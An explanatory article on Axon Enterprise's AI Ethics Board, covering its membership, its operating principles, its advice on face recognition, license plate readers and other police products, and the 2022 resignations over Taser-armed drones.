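# Axon's AI Ethics Board: Its Members and Operating Principles

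## What was Axon's AI Ethics Board, and who sat on it?

Axon's AI Ethics Board was a group of outside experts who advised Axon Enterprise, an American supplier of police equipment, on the ethics of its artificial intelligence (AI) and related products. Axon founded the board in April 2018, and for its first years its full name was the AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board. Members had no power to approve, delay or veto a product. Nine of them resigned in June 2022 after Axon announced that it would develop drones armed with Tasers, and the board disbanded soon afterwards.

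### The company and its reasons

Axon started in 1993 and traded as Taser International until 2017. Its best-known product, the Taser, fires barbed probes that carry an electric current and make a person's muscles contract involuntarily. In the report *Axon’s Project ION* (2023), former board members Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues wrote that about 94 percent of US policing agencies issue Tasers and that Axon is the country's largest producer of body-worn cameras. Axon also sells Axon Evidence, a cloud service in which police departments store and manage footage and other digital evidence. Axon has told investors that over 95 percent of American state and local police agencies use its technology, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

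The company changed its name in 2017 as chief executive Rick Smith wanted to shift its emphasis from stun guns to cameras, data storage and software, according to MuckRock's early 2019 article *Shifting from Tasers to AI, Axon wants to use terabytes of data*. Axon offered free body cameras to any US police agency, along with a year's subscription to its storage service. It stood to gain recurring subscription revenue and a growing stock of footage for improving its software. It bought two video analysis companies, Dextro and Misfit, in February 2017, and by the time of MuckRock's article it reported having access to 40 petabytes of law enforcement data. It planned to use AI to draft police reports from body camera video, make stored footage searchable and blur faces before footage was released to the public.

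Software that finds faces in order to blur them is fairly close to face matching software, which identifies a person by comparing their face with a database. On the day the board launched, Segarra (2018) reported in *Police Body Cameras Could Get Facial Recognition Technology* that Axon was considering adding face matching to its cameras.

Axon's launch announcement (Axon, 2018) said the board's mission was to provide "expert guidance", with particular attention to how AI affects communities. The board would meet twice a year, and Axon would publish one or two reports annually on its work. Smith said that Axon had created the board "to ensure any AI technology in public safety is developed responsibly", but its design did not give it the power to ensure this. In the Axon AI Ethics Board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), the members wrote that their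 purpose was to guide and advise, "not to formally approve particular products". Jeremy Gillula, a founding member, told MuckRock that, to Gillula's knowledge, the board could not force anyone at Axon to do anything, and that its power lay in "the ability to speak".

### The roster

Twenty-one people sat on the board at one time or another. The table gives the post each person held when they joined, except for Ryan Calo and Jennifer Lynch, whose posts are from around the time they left.

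| Joined | Member | Post | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Ali Farhadi | Associate professor of computer science, University of Washington; chief executive, Xnor.ai | AI |
| | Barry Friedman | Law professor, New York University; director, Policing Project | Law |
| | Jeremy Gillula | Privacy and civil liberties technologist | Civil liberties |
| | Jim Bueermann | President, Police Foundation | Policing |
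| | Miles Brundage | Research fellow, Future of Humanity Institute, University of Oxford | AI |
| | Tracy Ann Kosa | Fellow, Stanford University; adjunct professor, Seattle University School of Law | Academia |
| | Vera Bumpers | Chief, Houston Metro Police Department | Policing |
| | Walt McNeil | Sheriff, Leon County, Florida | Policing |
| March 2019 | Mecole Jordan (later McBride) | Executive director, United Congress of Community and Religious Organizations | Community organizing |
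| | Christy Lopez | Distinguished visitor from practice, Georgetown University Law Center | Law |
| | Kathleen O'Toole | Former Seattle police chief and Boston police commissioner | Policing |
| March 2020 | Wael Abd-Almageed | Research associate professor of engineering, University of Southern California | AI |
| | Danielle Citron | Law professor, Boston University | Law |
| | Chris Harris | Campaign coordinator, Texas Appleseed | Advocacy |
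| December 2020 | Carmen Best | Former Seattle police chief | Policing |
| Early 2021 | Charlie Beck | Former Los Angeles police chief | Policing |
| | Rebekah Delsol | Senior managing policy officer, Open Society Justice Initiative | Advocacy |
| | Giles Herdale | Associate fellow, Royal United Services Institute | Security research |
| | Warren Stanley | Former commissioner, California Highway Patrol | Policing |
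| After early 2021 (probable) | Ryan Calo | Law professor, University of Washington | Law |
| | Jennifer Lynch | Surveillance litigation director, Electronic Frontier Foundation | Civil liberties |

Two of the founders had a second role. Friedman's Policing Project later staffed the board, and Kosa became its ombudsperson, the member Axon employees could go to with ethical concerns.

Axon (2019) announced the first additions to the board, including Jordan, whose background in community organizing was new to it. The United Congress was a grassroots alliance in Chicago, and Jordan had earlier coordinated the Grassroots Alliance for Police Accountability, according to Personal Democracy Forum's *Mecole Jordan*. The next three members brought more specialized knowledge. Abd-Almageed worked on biometrics, manipulated video and removing bias from algorithms, Citron taught privacy and civil rights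 law, and Harris had campaigned against racial disparities in criminal justice and worked in the software industry. Biometric Update's *Axon increases AI Ethics Board diversity with three new members* noted that the three raised the representation of women and minorities on the board. Axon (2020) then announced the appointment of Best, the first Black woman to lead Seattle's police. Two members from the United Kingdom were among those who joined in early 2021, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*.

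The board member named Mecole Jordan in 2019 is the same person as the Mecole McBride who resigned in 2022. The Policing Project's *Advisory Board / Mecole Jordan-McBride* uses both surnames and lists the same former post at the United Congress. By January 2023 McBride was advocacy director at the Policing Project, which had staffed the board, so two of the former members who wrote *Axon's Project ION* had ties to that center.

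Calo and Lynch most likely joined between the spring of 2021 and the spring of 2022. Neither was among the eleven members the board listed in June 2019, and the Policing Project did not include them among the recruits of 2020 or early 2021. Both resigned in June 2022.

Departures are even less clear. All eight founders were on the board in June 2019. If nobody had left, the recruits of 2020 and early 2021 would have brought it to nineteen members, but by mid-2022 it had about a dozen. Of the eleven members in June 2019, only Friedman, Brundage and McBride were among the nine who signed the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). At least seven of the other eight must have left over those three years.

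Accounts of the board's final size differ by one, so "about a dozen" is the best description. Friedman and colleagues counted twelve members, which fits the eight-to-four vote the board took in its last weeks. Henriquez (2022), in *Axon Ethics Board members resign after company announces plans*, gave thirteen. WIRED's story *Axon’s Taser-Drone Plans Prompt AI Ethics Board Resignations* also points to thirteen, since it reported that four members, including Best, Beck and Stanley, did not sign the resignation letter. The fourth may have been Herdale, the only 2020 or 2021 recruit who is not among the nine who signed or those three. Twelve seems the safer figure because it is the former members' own count.

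### How members got their seats

Axon chose the board's founding members in consultation with some of them. For members added up to June 2019, the founding members suggested names, the sitting board ratified them, and Axon made the appointments. According to the board's first report, the company was "entirely welcoming" of members' suggestions and helped with recruiting.

This gave members some protection against a company that might prefer friendly advisers. But several members raised the problem that a board choosing its own successors can perpetuate itself. At its April 2019 meeting, the board discussed a more orderly way to nominate people, and its report two months later listed clearer selection protocols as work still to do.

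Members said they joined mainly because Axon had promised them a high degree of independence and access to information, and because the company's size offered a chance to influence how police use technology more broadly. Money mattered less to them. Axon covered travel expenses and paid members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each full meeting, or $15,000 for those who attended both of the year's meetings. Some members kept the meeting fee, some gave it to charity and others declined it.

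### The letter of April 26, 2018

Before choosing the board's founding members, Axon also approached people from civil liberties and racial justice groups, but most said no. One reason, the board later wrote, was that members had to sign non-disclosure agreements, which some in the civil rights community were reluctant to do.

On the day of the board's first meeting, 42 organizations published an open letter to it. Upturn's *Letter to Axon’s AI Ethics Board on Face Recognition and Body-Worn Cameras* credits the text to three of them: Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights; the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights; and Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology. The other signatories included the American Civil Liberties Union, the NAACP, Color of Change, Data for Black Lives, the Algorithmic Justice League, and local groups from North Carolina, Detroit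 and elsewhere. All 42 organizations asked the board to hold Axon to its word and made four demands.

1. **Some products are unethical to deploy under any conditions.** Their chief example was real-time face recognition on live body camera video. The signatories argued that it would chill free speech and association, especially at protests, and that its error rates would probably differ by race and gender. A false match could also lead an officer to see a person as more dangerous than they were and to use more force. In their view no policy or safeguard could reduce these risks enough.

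2. **The people most affected must be at the center of the review.** The signatories granted that the board included respected academics, practitioners, advocates and police representatives. What it lacked was anyone speaking for the most heavily policed communities, and without them, they wrote, an ethics process "will have no legitimacy". They named survivors of mass incarceration and of police violence, and community members who live among them.

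3. **Axon must use every available means to limit unethical uses by its customers.** Better product design would not be enough. Axon could write prohibited uses into its contracts, withdraw products from agencies that broke the terms, or refuse to sell a feature until an agency had adopted enforceable safeguards. Where none of this would work, the board should recommend against the product.

4. **The board should review all of Axon's digital products.** Evidence.com, as Axon Evidence was then generally known, held sensitive material about officers and civilians. Axon Citizen, a tool through which the public sends tips and evidence to police, could amplify racial bias. Neither had to contain any AI to raise such concerns.

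Gillula was technology policy director at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that signed the letter. EFF explained in its post about the letter that Gillula had joined the board in a personal capacity, did not represent EFF there, and had taken no part in writing or reviewing the letter. Lynch, who also worked for EFF, later served on the same terms, as EFF (2022) disclosed.

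### The board's reply

The board answered the letter in its first report, fourteen months later, and attached a copy. It conceded much of the criticism of its membership. The members thought their board more diverse than similar ones but "not as diverse as it should be", and they did not claim to represent everyone with a stake in Axon's products. They also noted that nearly all of them were based in the United States, while Axon sold its products in many other countries. In the company's defense, they pointed out that Axon had invited people from the groups that were now complaining. The board still regretted the refusals, because the knowledge of those who had declined "would be invaluable in our work".

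This defense is fair but limited. The letter asked for people who had lived through incarceration or police violence, or who directly represented those who had, and inviting national civil liberties figures does not obviously meet that request. By June 2019 the board said it had "at least one member from affected communities", but it did not name that person.

The board's answers to the coalition's other demands were mixed. Its members judged face recognition too unreliable and too uneven across races and genders to justify its use on body cameras, but they left open whether better technology might one day change that. The coalition had wanted them to rule it out permanently. The board and the coalition were closer on customers' conduct. Axon said in early meetings that it could not dictate how police used its products, and the board reported that it had "continually pushed back". It urged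 Axon to design products that are hard to misuse and easy to audit. The board declined to review every digital product, saying that its members had neither the time nor the expertise, and chose to concentrate on AI products that were planned or in development.

### How the mix changed

Sorting people by their main post gives a rough check of whether the board later fixed the problems with its membership. The categories overlap: Farhadi and Abd-Almageed, for instance, were academics as well as AI specialists, and Citron was also vice president of a civil rights group. The 2022 column leaves out Herdale because it uses the former members' count of twelve.

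| Background | April 2018 | June 2019 | June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| AI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Law and other academia | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Civil liberties, advocacy and community organizing | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **8** | **11** | **12** |

People from policing held three of the board's eight seats at the start and four of eleven a year later, and they remained the largest group. After 2019 their share fell further, to a quarter by June 2022. By then, a third of the board (Delsol, Harris, Lynch and McBride) worked in civil liberties, advocacy or community organizing.

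The police group also changed in a way the totals don't show. Bumpers and McNeil were running law enforcement agencies when Axon appointed them, which made them potential customers of the company they were advising. Best, Beck and Stanley had left their commands before they joined.

On paper, the 2022 board came much closer to what the coalition had asked for. Harris and McBride had both worked with people caught up in the criminal justice system, and McBride had supervised programs for the formerly incarcerated. In its letter, the coalition accepted advocates as part of the answer but also asked for survivors themselves. The members' job titles don't show whether any of the twenty-one was a survivor.

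## What did the operating principles require of Axon?

The operating principles were six written promises about when Axon would consult the board and what information it would share. In its first report, the Axon AI Ethics Board called them "commitments from Axon to the Board" and distinguished them from any ethical values members might apply to a product. The principles were meant to give members the information they needed and protect their independence. To judge products, members wrote a separate Product Evaluation Framework, a four-step method for weighing the benefits and drawbacks of a proposed use.

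In its open letter, the coalition had asked for firm limits, but the operating principles included none. Axon could have followed all six principles and still sold the product the coalition most opposed, as long as it consulted the board and made the disclosures it had promised.

According to the board, members established the principles at their first meeting, on April 26, 2018. Axon announced that day that the meeting was setting guidelines for AI product development. But Police1's *With great power comes great responsibility*, a sponsored article from later that spring or summer, said the board would form its operating guidelines at a future meeting. Perhaps members agreed on the substance in April and finished the wording afterwards. Axon put the principles on its website, but The Markup found that by September 2023 the page led to a letter from Smith about the drone project. The board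 had attached a copy of the principles to its June 2019 report.

### The six promises

Software that blurs faces in body camera footage is a good way to test how much each promise required of Axon. Axon consulted the board about one such product, Redaction Assistant, which it released in May 2019. The board strongly supported this kind of software because police departments that cannot blur footage cheaply may not release it at all. The questions about blurring in the list below are hypothetical unless attributed to the board.

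1. **Axon would consult the board about new technology that might carry substantial ethical risks.** Members would get a chance to discuss the pros and cons and the most ethical way to proceed. The promise covered any new "police technology", so it applied to weapons as well as to AI. In a discussion of blurring software, a member could have argued against a feature before engineers built it, such as a permanent index of every face the software had found.

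2. **Axon would build tools for overseeing how police used its technology, and would tell the board how those tools were working.** A typical tool is an audit log, which records who used a system and what they did with it. A log of blurring decisions might reveal that a department was hiding its officers' faces and leaving bystanders' faces visible. Members could ask whether Axon had built such a log and whether it worked. Axon did not promise that police departments would have to use the tools or publish the results.

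3. **Axon would explain the logic of its algorithms.** It owed the board an account of the thinking behind each model, what the model was for, how someone might misuse it and what Axon was doing to prevent that. A former police chief or a civil liberties lawyer could then look for misuses that the engineers had missed. The board did raise one about face detection. Axon told members that it was working only on detecting faces and following the same face through a video, and that nobody there was building face matching into a product. Members replied in a footnote that knowledge, "once learned, is retained and potentially could be adapted to other uses".

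4. **Axon would describe its training data and what it had done about bias.** Training data are the examples from which a model learns. Axon had to show that it had considered possible biases in them, and explain how it had reduced any harm from bias or inaccuracy. Suppose that the training footage for blurring software contained few people with dark skin. The software might then miss their faces more often, and police would release footage that exposed them. A member could ask for the rate of missed faces in each group. But Axon promised only a description of the data, so members who wanted to run their own tests would have needed its further cooperation.

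5. **Axon would list every input that an algorithm used when it ran, and describe each one.** This list would let a member spot information that the software had no good reason to use. Blurring software should need little more than the video itself. If the list also included the location of the recording or the name of the person filmed, a member could ask why. The promise applied to every AI algorithm "running on our devices or services", which would seem to include software that Axon had bought from another company.

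6. **Axon would tell the board how it protected data, and discuss those measures with members.** Blurring a video for release does not remove the original. A member could ask who was able to open the unblurred version, how long it stayed on Axon's servers and whether Axon's own engineers could use it.

The *Second Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes a case of disclosure. Axon had told board members early on that it planned to add a license plate reader, which automatically reads and records vehicle plates, to its dashboard cameras. The board published what it had learned so far. The camera would scan three lanes of traffic. Its accuracy approached 100 percent in ideal conditions but could fall depending on lighting, distance and the relative speed of the vehicles. It would register a plate only if the software's confidence that it had read all the characters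 correctly was at least 90 percent.

Details like these let members reason about errors. If the software's confidence scores were reliable, a reading that barely passed the threshold would have about a one in ten chance of containing a wrong character. A misread plate can lead officers to stop an innocent driver, so the board recommended that officers never stop a driver based on an alert alone and that they first check the plate by eye. The board's list had nothing on training data, although members expected more details in time. The principles set no deadline for Axon to supply them.

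### "Considering" and "before launching"

Axon promised to give the board an opportunity to discuss technologies that might carry substantial ethical risks when the company was "considering" them. It also promised that, "before launching" products that raised ethical concerns, it would discuss them with the board so that members could give guidance on their development.

Years can pass between when a company first considers a product, while it is still an idea, and when it launches the product, which usually means customers can buy it. In between, the company decides to go ahead, designs and tests the product, and often announces it. Neither part of the promise mentions public announcements. On a narrow reading, Axon could announce that it was developing a product, talk to the board a month later, and still have consulted members before the launch.

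The word "considering" makes this narrow reading hard to accept. A company that has told the public it will develop something has largely stopped considering whether to do so, and board members consulted then have little chance to influence the decision. The stated reason for consulting before a launch, to guide development, also suggests early contact, since such guidance is of little use once development is over. The board understood the principles this way in June 2019, when it asked Axon to keep complying with them by involving it in the "earliest possible stages of new or anticipated products". Members had found that early advice could steer Axon's research, and that design changes could become too expensive later.

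Even this more generous reading leaves gaps. The principle did not specify who would decide whether a risk was "substantial", so in practice the judgment fell to Axon, which knew about its products first. It set no minimum notice, so Axon could have claimed that a hurried briefing was an opportunity to discuss. It also left unclear whether discussing one use of a technology covered a very different use. The wording mattered in 2022, when Friedman told The Markup that the principles required consultation before Axon went public with its drone plan, while Smith said he had discussed the possibility of such a product with the board, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

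### Where employees could take concerns

The principles gave Axon's employees two people to contact if they had concerns. Employees can often tell when a company is withholding something, while outside members can't easily do so.

The first was the board lead, Mike Wagers, an Axon vice president who was also the company's liaison with the board. Wagers worked outside the AI team's chain of command, so an engineer could report a problem to him without going through the managers responsible for the product. The board lead's job was to work with Axon's leadership to try to resolve concerns.

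Employees could also go to the ombudsperson, a board member whom the board would choose each year. The ombudsperson would raise their concerns with other board members and Axon's leadership. Tracy Ann Kosa held the post in June 2019 and had already met with employees. Kosa, a privacy specialist, worked on Google's cloud platform and had earlier led Microsoft's global privacy compliance program, according to Police1. The principles gave a university email address for Kosa, so employees could contact someone outside Axon at an address the company did not run.

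Kosa was the better choice for an employee with a complaint about Axon's leaders, for instance that they were planning to bypass the board, because Wagers was independent of the AI team but not of the company. The board said it would hear staff concerns "without fear of attribution", but the principles contained no promise of anonymity and no protection against retaliation. They were also inconsistent about who could use the ombudsperson. They opened both channels to anyone in the company but described the ombudsperson as hearing concerns "from the AI team".

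*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) says that for such a board to help whistleblowers, employees have to know about and trust the reporting channel, and at least one board member needs relevant expertise. It suggests that the ethics board could take a case to the company's board of directors, which can make managers act. Axon's principles mentioned only "Axon leadership".

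### Advice without a veto

The principles gave the board no veto, and they did not oblige Axon to follow its advice or even reply to it. In its first report, the board asked Axon to respond publicly to its conclusions, which it probably would not have needed to do if the principles had already required a reply. Members also suggested products to Axon, while acknowledging that Axon was "under no obligation" to pursue them. Jim Bueermann, the founding member who ran the first meeting, said Axon was also "under no obligation" to have a board at all.

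The nine members who resigned in 2022 wrote in a statement published by the Policing Project that they had all joined on the understanding that they were "advisory only". They also wrote that they had seen Axon reject their advice before.

The principles also set no penalty for breaking them. This made little difference in June 2019, when the board found that Axon had followed them closely. But it left members with few options if Axon's attitude changed.

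Axon's board had no veto, which was usual for an ethics board. Schuett and colleagues knew of only one with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. They explain that a company and its board can agree by contract to make the board's decisions binding and can attach penalties to a breach. Even then, the board cannot force the company to comply, and the worst legal consequence is that the company becomes liable for breaking the contract.

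A penalty for failing to consult the board would have been a much smaller concession. Axon could have kept full control over its products and still agreed to pay, or to delay an announcement, if it went ahead without asking the board. Without such a term, members had to rely on the informal pressure that Schuett and colleagues describe, such as publishing their views or threatening to resign. Both work mainly through bad publicity, so their effect depends on what members are free to say.

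### The non-disclosure agreements

Each member signed a limited non-disclosure agreement with Axon, but Axon's duty to consult the members rested on a published promise with no stated penalty for breaking it.

The agreements protected trade secrets and other proprietary information. Members also had to keep all information and conversation about a technology confidential while it was in development. They could discuss it once Axon made it public, but had to stay silent about it if Axon never brought it to production.

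Under the rule on abandoned products, members who talked Axon out of a harmful product that nobody outside had heard of could not tell the public they had done so. The board may therefore have had successes that outsiders don't know about and cannot count.

The board did not explain why the agreements had put off some of the civil rights figures Axon invited, and the coalition's open letter did not mention the agreements. One likely worry is that an advocate who learned of a dangerous product in development could not have warned the people it would affect until Axon chose to reveal it. Even after resigning in protest, the advocate could not have explained publicly what was wrong with the product.

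The members who signed saw the agreements as a condition of access. They needed candid answers about unfinished products, and they accepted that Axon had legitimate reasons to keep those products secret. After fourteen months, they judged that the agreements had encouraged open conversation with Axon's employees and had not restricted what they could say publicly about the company or about technology in general. They did not need Axon's permission to speak to journalists. As far as they knew, Axon had agreed every time they wanted to share information that the agreements arguably covered.

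That record is encouraging, but it comes from a period of good relations, and Axon could have refused the permission it gave freely in 2019. The agreements also continued to affect what members published after they resigned. In January 2023, Friedman and colleagues explained that they could comment on aspects of products that Axon had already disclosed. Their report on the Taser drone used only product information that Axon had made public, in places such as press releases, statements by its leaders and patent filings.

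## How did the board work with Axon's staff?

The board met in full twice a year, usually for two days. The first meeting was at Axon's headquarters in Scottsdale, Arizona, in April 2018, the second at New York University's law school that October, and the third at Axon's Seattle office in April 2019. Members who could not travel could join remotely. An agenda set the topics, but the board called the conversation "freewheeling after that".

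Axon staff took part in the board's meetings. Rick Smith came regularly, as did Moji Solgi, who ran Axon's AI and machine learning work, Jenner Holden, its chief information security officer, and employees who worked on products and privacy. Mike Wagers, the board lead, attended every meeting. Board members could therefore question the people who made the decisions, and Smith heard their objections in person. But the members were also debating Axon's plans in front of the company that had appointed them, and their first report mentions no sessions without Axon staff.

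Between meetings, members sent written questions to engineers and product managers. They wrote in June 2019 that the answers were detailed and that Axon had always provided the information they asked for. After the second meeting, they set up a subcommittee on face recognition to speed up the work. It talked by phone. Brundage, Friedman, Jordan, Kosa, Lopez and O'Toole served on it at some point, alongside Axon employees.

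Even so, the full board met for only about four days a year, which limited what it could cover. Members received short briefings on the Taser 7, the Axon Body 3 camera and the Fleet 2 dashboard camera, but never deliberated about any of them.

In that first report, members judged that Axon had been "fastidious" about the operating principles. At first, this left them little time to study information or discuss it with each other, because Axon's staff filled much of each meeting with presentations to meet the principles' disclosure requirement. In one case, members learned about a product's development shortly before the meeting at which they were supposed to discuss it. They saw no ill intent in this and attributed it to the usual rush of getting a new board started.

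Members complained after the second meeting, and Axon began sending briefings in advance, often as short videos. The board planned its meetings around product timelines so that members could comment before a design was too far along.

### The Policing Project's role

Some members also worried that the meetings were not making enough progress. Partly in response, Axon asked the Policing Project, Friedman's center at New York University, to staff the board. The other members heard of the decision and could have objected, but nobody did. The center's staff, mainly Farhang Heydari, drafted the agendas, and control of the agenda mattered a good deal because the board had so little meeting time. They also led discussions and reviewed Axon's presentations beforehand. According to the Policing Project, they did research and drafted the board's reports as well.

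Axon paid the center $20,000 toward staffing the board and preparing the first report. If all eleven people on the board in June 2019 had attended both meetings and kept their $15,000 each, Axon would have paid another $165,000 a year. The fee is probably too small to make an established law professor or police chief dependent on Axon, though it might make a member slower to quit.

A more serious concern is that Friedman advised Axon as a board member while directing the center that took Axon's money and set the board's agenda. Having Axon's own employees do the center's work would have been worse for independence, but a secretariat with no ties to any member would have been better.

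Regina Holloway, a senior program manager at the Policing Project, moved to Axon as vice president of community impact on July 13, 2020 (Axon, 2020). According to Giacobbe's *Regina Holloway's Career in Police Oversight Takes a New Turn*, Friedman had approached her about joining. "I thought it was crazy," Holloway recalled.

Holloway had investigated police shootings in Chicago, and the job gave someone with that experience a senior post inside Axon. But it also meant that a board member had helped recruit for the company he was advising. The Policing Project, Holloway's former employer, later listed the hire among the results of the board's advice that Axon treat communities, not police departments, as its real customers.

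McBride was the Policing Project's advocacy director by January 2023, seven months after the resignations, but it is unclear when the job began. A list of the center's advisers in a document from the American Law Institute (2024) includes McBride, under the name Mecole Jordan. The list describes Art Acevedo as Houston's police chief, a job Acevedo left in early 2021, so McBride was advising the center by then, while serving on Axon's board. The same list includes the chief executives of two other police technology companies, ShotSpotter and Mark43. Chris Harris, another former member of Axon's board, also appears on the Policing Project's *Advisory Board* page.

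These ties don't seem to have made the board lenient toward Axon. Its reports contained conclusions that must have been unwelcome to the company, and Friedman, Harris and McBride all resigned in 2022. But the ties may have influenced the kind of advice the board gave. The Policing Project's mission is to bring "democratic accountability" to policing, and both of the board's 2019 reports said that communities should decide, through an open process, whether their police may use a technology. By contrast, the coalition that wrote to the board in 2018 had wanted some products ruled out altogether.

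### The Product Evaluation Framework

Board members wrote the Product Evaluation Framework to guide their discussions, and they wanted Axon's engineers to use it too. Four of its questions cover benefits and seven cover costs. Members warned that the framework was not "a calculator that produces clear answers".

They tried it on three possible uses of face recognition: identifying a driver who has forgotten her license, finding missing people whose families have registered them, and spotting people on a local "most wanted" list. The board did not publish a full analysis of any of the three, but its comments on the driver case fit the four steps as follows.

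1. **Describe the use, without settling every detail of the design.** An officer stops a car, and the driver does not have her license. The officer uses face recognition to confirm who she is.

2. **Assess the benefits.** The driver might avoid a trip to the police station just to prove her identity. Members saw "great potential benefit" in this but did not know how often such trips happen. The board's police members asked around and heard that they might be fairly common. Members wanted firmer evidence, and they wanted to know how officers deal with the problem now. If nobody can identify a meaningful benefit, the review ends here.

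3. **Assess the costs.** A false match could give the driver someone else's criminal record, and the software made more errors with women, young people and people of color. Members considered allowing a scan only with the driver's consent, but people often feel unable to refuse a police officer. They cited a study of 18 million traffic stops in North Carolina in which officers were twice as likely to search black men by consent as white men. Police might also start using the software for other purposes, such as finding people with open warrants for minor offenses.

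4. **Look for a design that keeps the benefits and reduces the costs.** Body camera batteries could not support continuous scanning through a shift, so an officer would probably have to start each scan. Axon could require the officer to state a reason aloud first, or to get a supervisor's approval. Members preferred cameras that did not keep the images. The choice of database was harder. Mugshots limit how many people police can identify, but they reflect unequal patterns of arrest, while driver's license photos spread the burden more evenly. For this use, mugshots would not help much anyway, since police have never booked most drivers.

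Members expected to revisit the benefits and drawbacks once they had a design in mind. They made no final decision on the driver, but their general view that face recognition was too unreliable for body cameras ruled out the version that relied on it for the time being.

Starting with benefits is sensible because it makes a company show that a problem exists before it designs safeguards for the solution. The Framework is less helpful for reaching a decision, because two people could agree on the answers to all eleven questions and still disagree about whether Axon should build the product.

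The Policing Project reported that Axon had integrated the Framework into its product development by the end of 2020, though the project's summary gave no example of a product that had changed as a result. On the board's advice, Axon was already training employees about implicit bias by June 2019.

### Face matching on body cameras

In its 2019 advice, the board asked Axon to commit not to develop any face matching products, including for body cameras and for Axon Evidence, where police store their footage. It also asked the company to explain publicly its past work on face recognition and to help make training data more representative.

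Axon announced its decision on June 27, 2019. *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019) quoted Smith as saying that "current face matching technology raises serious ethical concerns". But the commitment EFF quoted was narrower than the board's request because it covered only face matching products "on our body cameras at this time". Xconomy's *As Cities Ban Face Recognition, Body-Cam Firm Axon Also Nixes It* reported that Axon also planned to continue its research with the board, including on ways to reduce bias.

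The Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off* glossed over this difference, reporting that Axon had agreed to the board's request not to develop face matching products. The words "at this time" were reasonable, since the board had left open whether better technology might change its answer. The omission of Axon Evidence was a bigger gap, because software that searched stored footage for faces could do much of what the board feared without running on a camera.

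It is also hard to know how much difference the board made. Axon said it had no face matching product in development to cancel. Battery life was a practical obstacle. Outside pressure was also growing. San Francisco had banned city use of face surveillance in May, and a California bill would have prohibited biometric technology on police cameras. The board probably led Axon to decide earlier and more publicly than it otherwise would have, though Axon returned to face recognition in 2025.

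### License plate readers and Fleet 3

Axon consulted the board before announcing its license plate readers. Members wrote in their second report that Axon had asked for their input while the product was in development. The timing supports this. Axon announced the readers on October 23, 2019, and the board released its report the same day, according to Security Today's *Axon Brings License Plate Recognition Technology, and Self-Regulation, To Police Dash Cameras* (2019). The Policing Project's *As Axon eyes entry into Automated License Plate Reader market, Ethics Board* (2019) gives the report's release date as October 24. Either way, members could not have written a long report with 15 recommendations in a day.

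(The Policing Project's later summary of 2020 dates the report to June 2019, but that was the month of the first report. The cover of the second says October 2019.)

Axon consulted the board's members, but they declined to endorse its entry into the market and said they "cannot and will not evaluate" that decision until they knew more about the product. They worried that a cheap reader inside an ordinary dashboard camera could go into every patrol car. Earlier readers had cost nearly $25,000 per vehicle, which limited how many a department could buy.

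The benefits were uncertain. The board cited figures from Maryland, where police systems read more than 29 million plates in the first half of 2012. Only 0.2 percent of the readings matched a plate on an alert list, and 97 percent of those matches were for registration or emissions violations. That leaves fewer than 2,000 matches for anything else, or about one in 17,000 readings.

Much of the board's advice followed from those numbers. It wanted departments to be able to limit alerts to serious matters, such as stolen cars and violent felonies, and to turn off immigration alerts. It wanted Axon's default settings to leave out unpaid fines and other minor offenses. Members also asked Axon to make the shortest workable period for keeping data the default, to log every search of old data, and never to take a share of fines. They had seen reports that another vendor gave police free readers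 and then added a 25 percent fee when drivers paid their fines at the roadside.

EFF called the report "damning" and noted that an oversight body created by a major police supplier was now making arguments advocates had made for years.

Axon made its announcement 12 months before it expected the first deployments of the new camera, Fleet 3, to leave time to work out controls, according to Government Fleet. During 2020 the board updated its recommendations and held a series of meetings with the company. Axon then agreed to adopt "nearly all" of the recommendations, the Policing Project reported. Fleet 3 began shipping on June 30, 2021, about 20 months after the announcement, and Axon (2021) described it as "built from the ground up with ethics in mind".

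This is the best evidence that the board could shape a product, but "nearly all" should be read with caution. The Policing Project staffed the board, so it was partly reporting on its own work. Its summary did not name the recommendations that Axon turned down. Some of those Axon accepted were easy to accept because Axon had offered them first. It had already told members that it could let departments choose their alerts and could build public websites showing how departments used the readers. Axon could not carry out some of the advice itself, such as holding a public debate before a police department buys the technology.

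At least some of the controls seem to have lasted. Axon told Kentucky legislators that its plate reader system requires users to give a reason for each search and that sharing between agencies is off by default. It also said that each agency "configures and controls the settings", so the protection still depends heavily on the police department.

The board also recommended that the Policing Project audit Flock Safety, Axon's partner on the plate readers, and the audit was under way by early 2021. The center knew the subject well, but it staffed the board, and an outside auditor would have avoided the question of favoritism.

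### The social media evidence feature

In 2020, after the murder of George Floyd, Axon developed new products in a campaign it called Sprint for Justice. One feature, Social Media and Webpage Evidence, let the public capture a post or web page and send it to police through Axon Citizen, the tip and evidence service the coalition had criticized in 2018.

Board members objected that police could receive private material or realistic fake videos, and that an easy way to report people's posts could lead to more policing of minor matters. They also objected that anyone submitting evidence of police misconduct would be sending it to the police, perhaps without enough protection for their identity.

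In response, Axon decided to "disconnect" the feature from Axon Citizen, according to the Policing Project's news post about 2020. The Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board*, a shorter summary of the same year, says that Axon "discontinued" it. If Axon only disconnected the feature, it may have kept the capture tool for some other use, such as by police investigators. The news post is more detailed, so it is safer to conclude only that Axon closed the public's route for sending such material to police. Even then, the board's advice led Axon to withdraw something it had already developed, which the face matching decision had not required.

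### Advice that Axon rejected

In the statement that the Policing Project published, the members who resigned in 2022 did not say which advice Axon had rejected in the past. Based on the public record, they may have meant the few Fleet 3 recommendations that Axon did not adopt, the parts of the face matching advice that its 2019 commitment left out, or both. Axon may also have rejected other advice that the non-disclosure agreements kept private.

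## Did Axon keep its promise to consult the board?

Axon consulted the board for more than a year about a plan to let police use drones armed with Tasers. It then gave members about two days' notice before announcing that it would develop Taser drones for schools. The first operating principle required Axon to let the board discuss ethically risky technology while the company was "considering" it, and to discuss worrying products with members "before launching" them. Axon followed the principle for the police plan but, on any fair reading, not for the school plan, though the principle's loose wording gives the company a partial defense.

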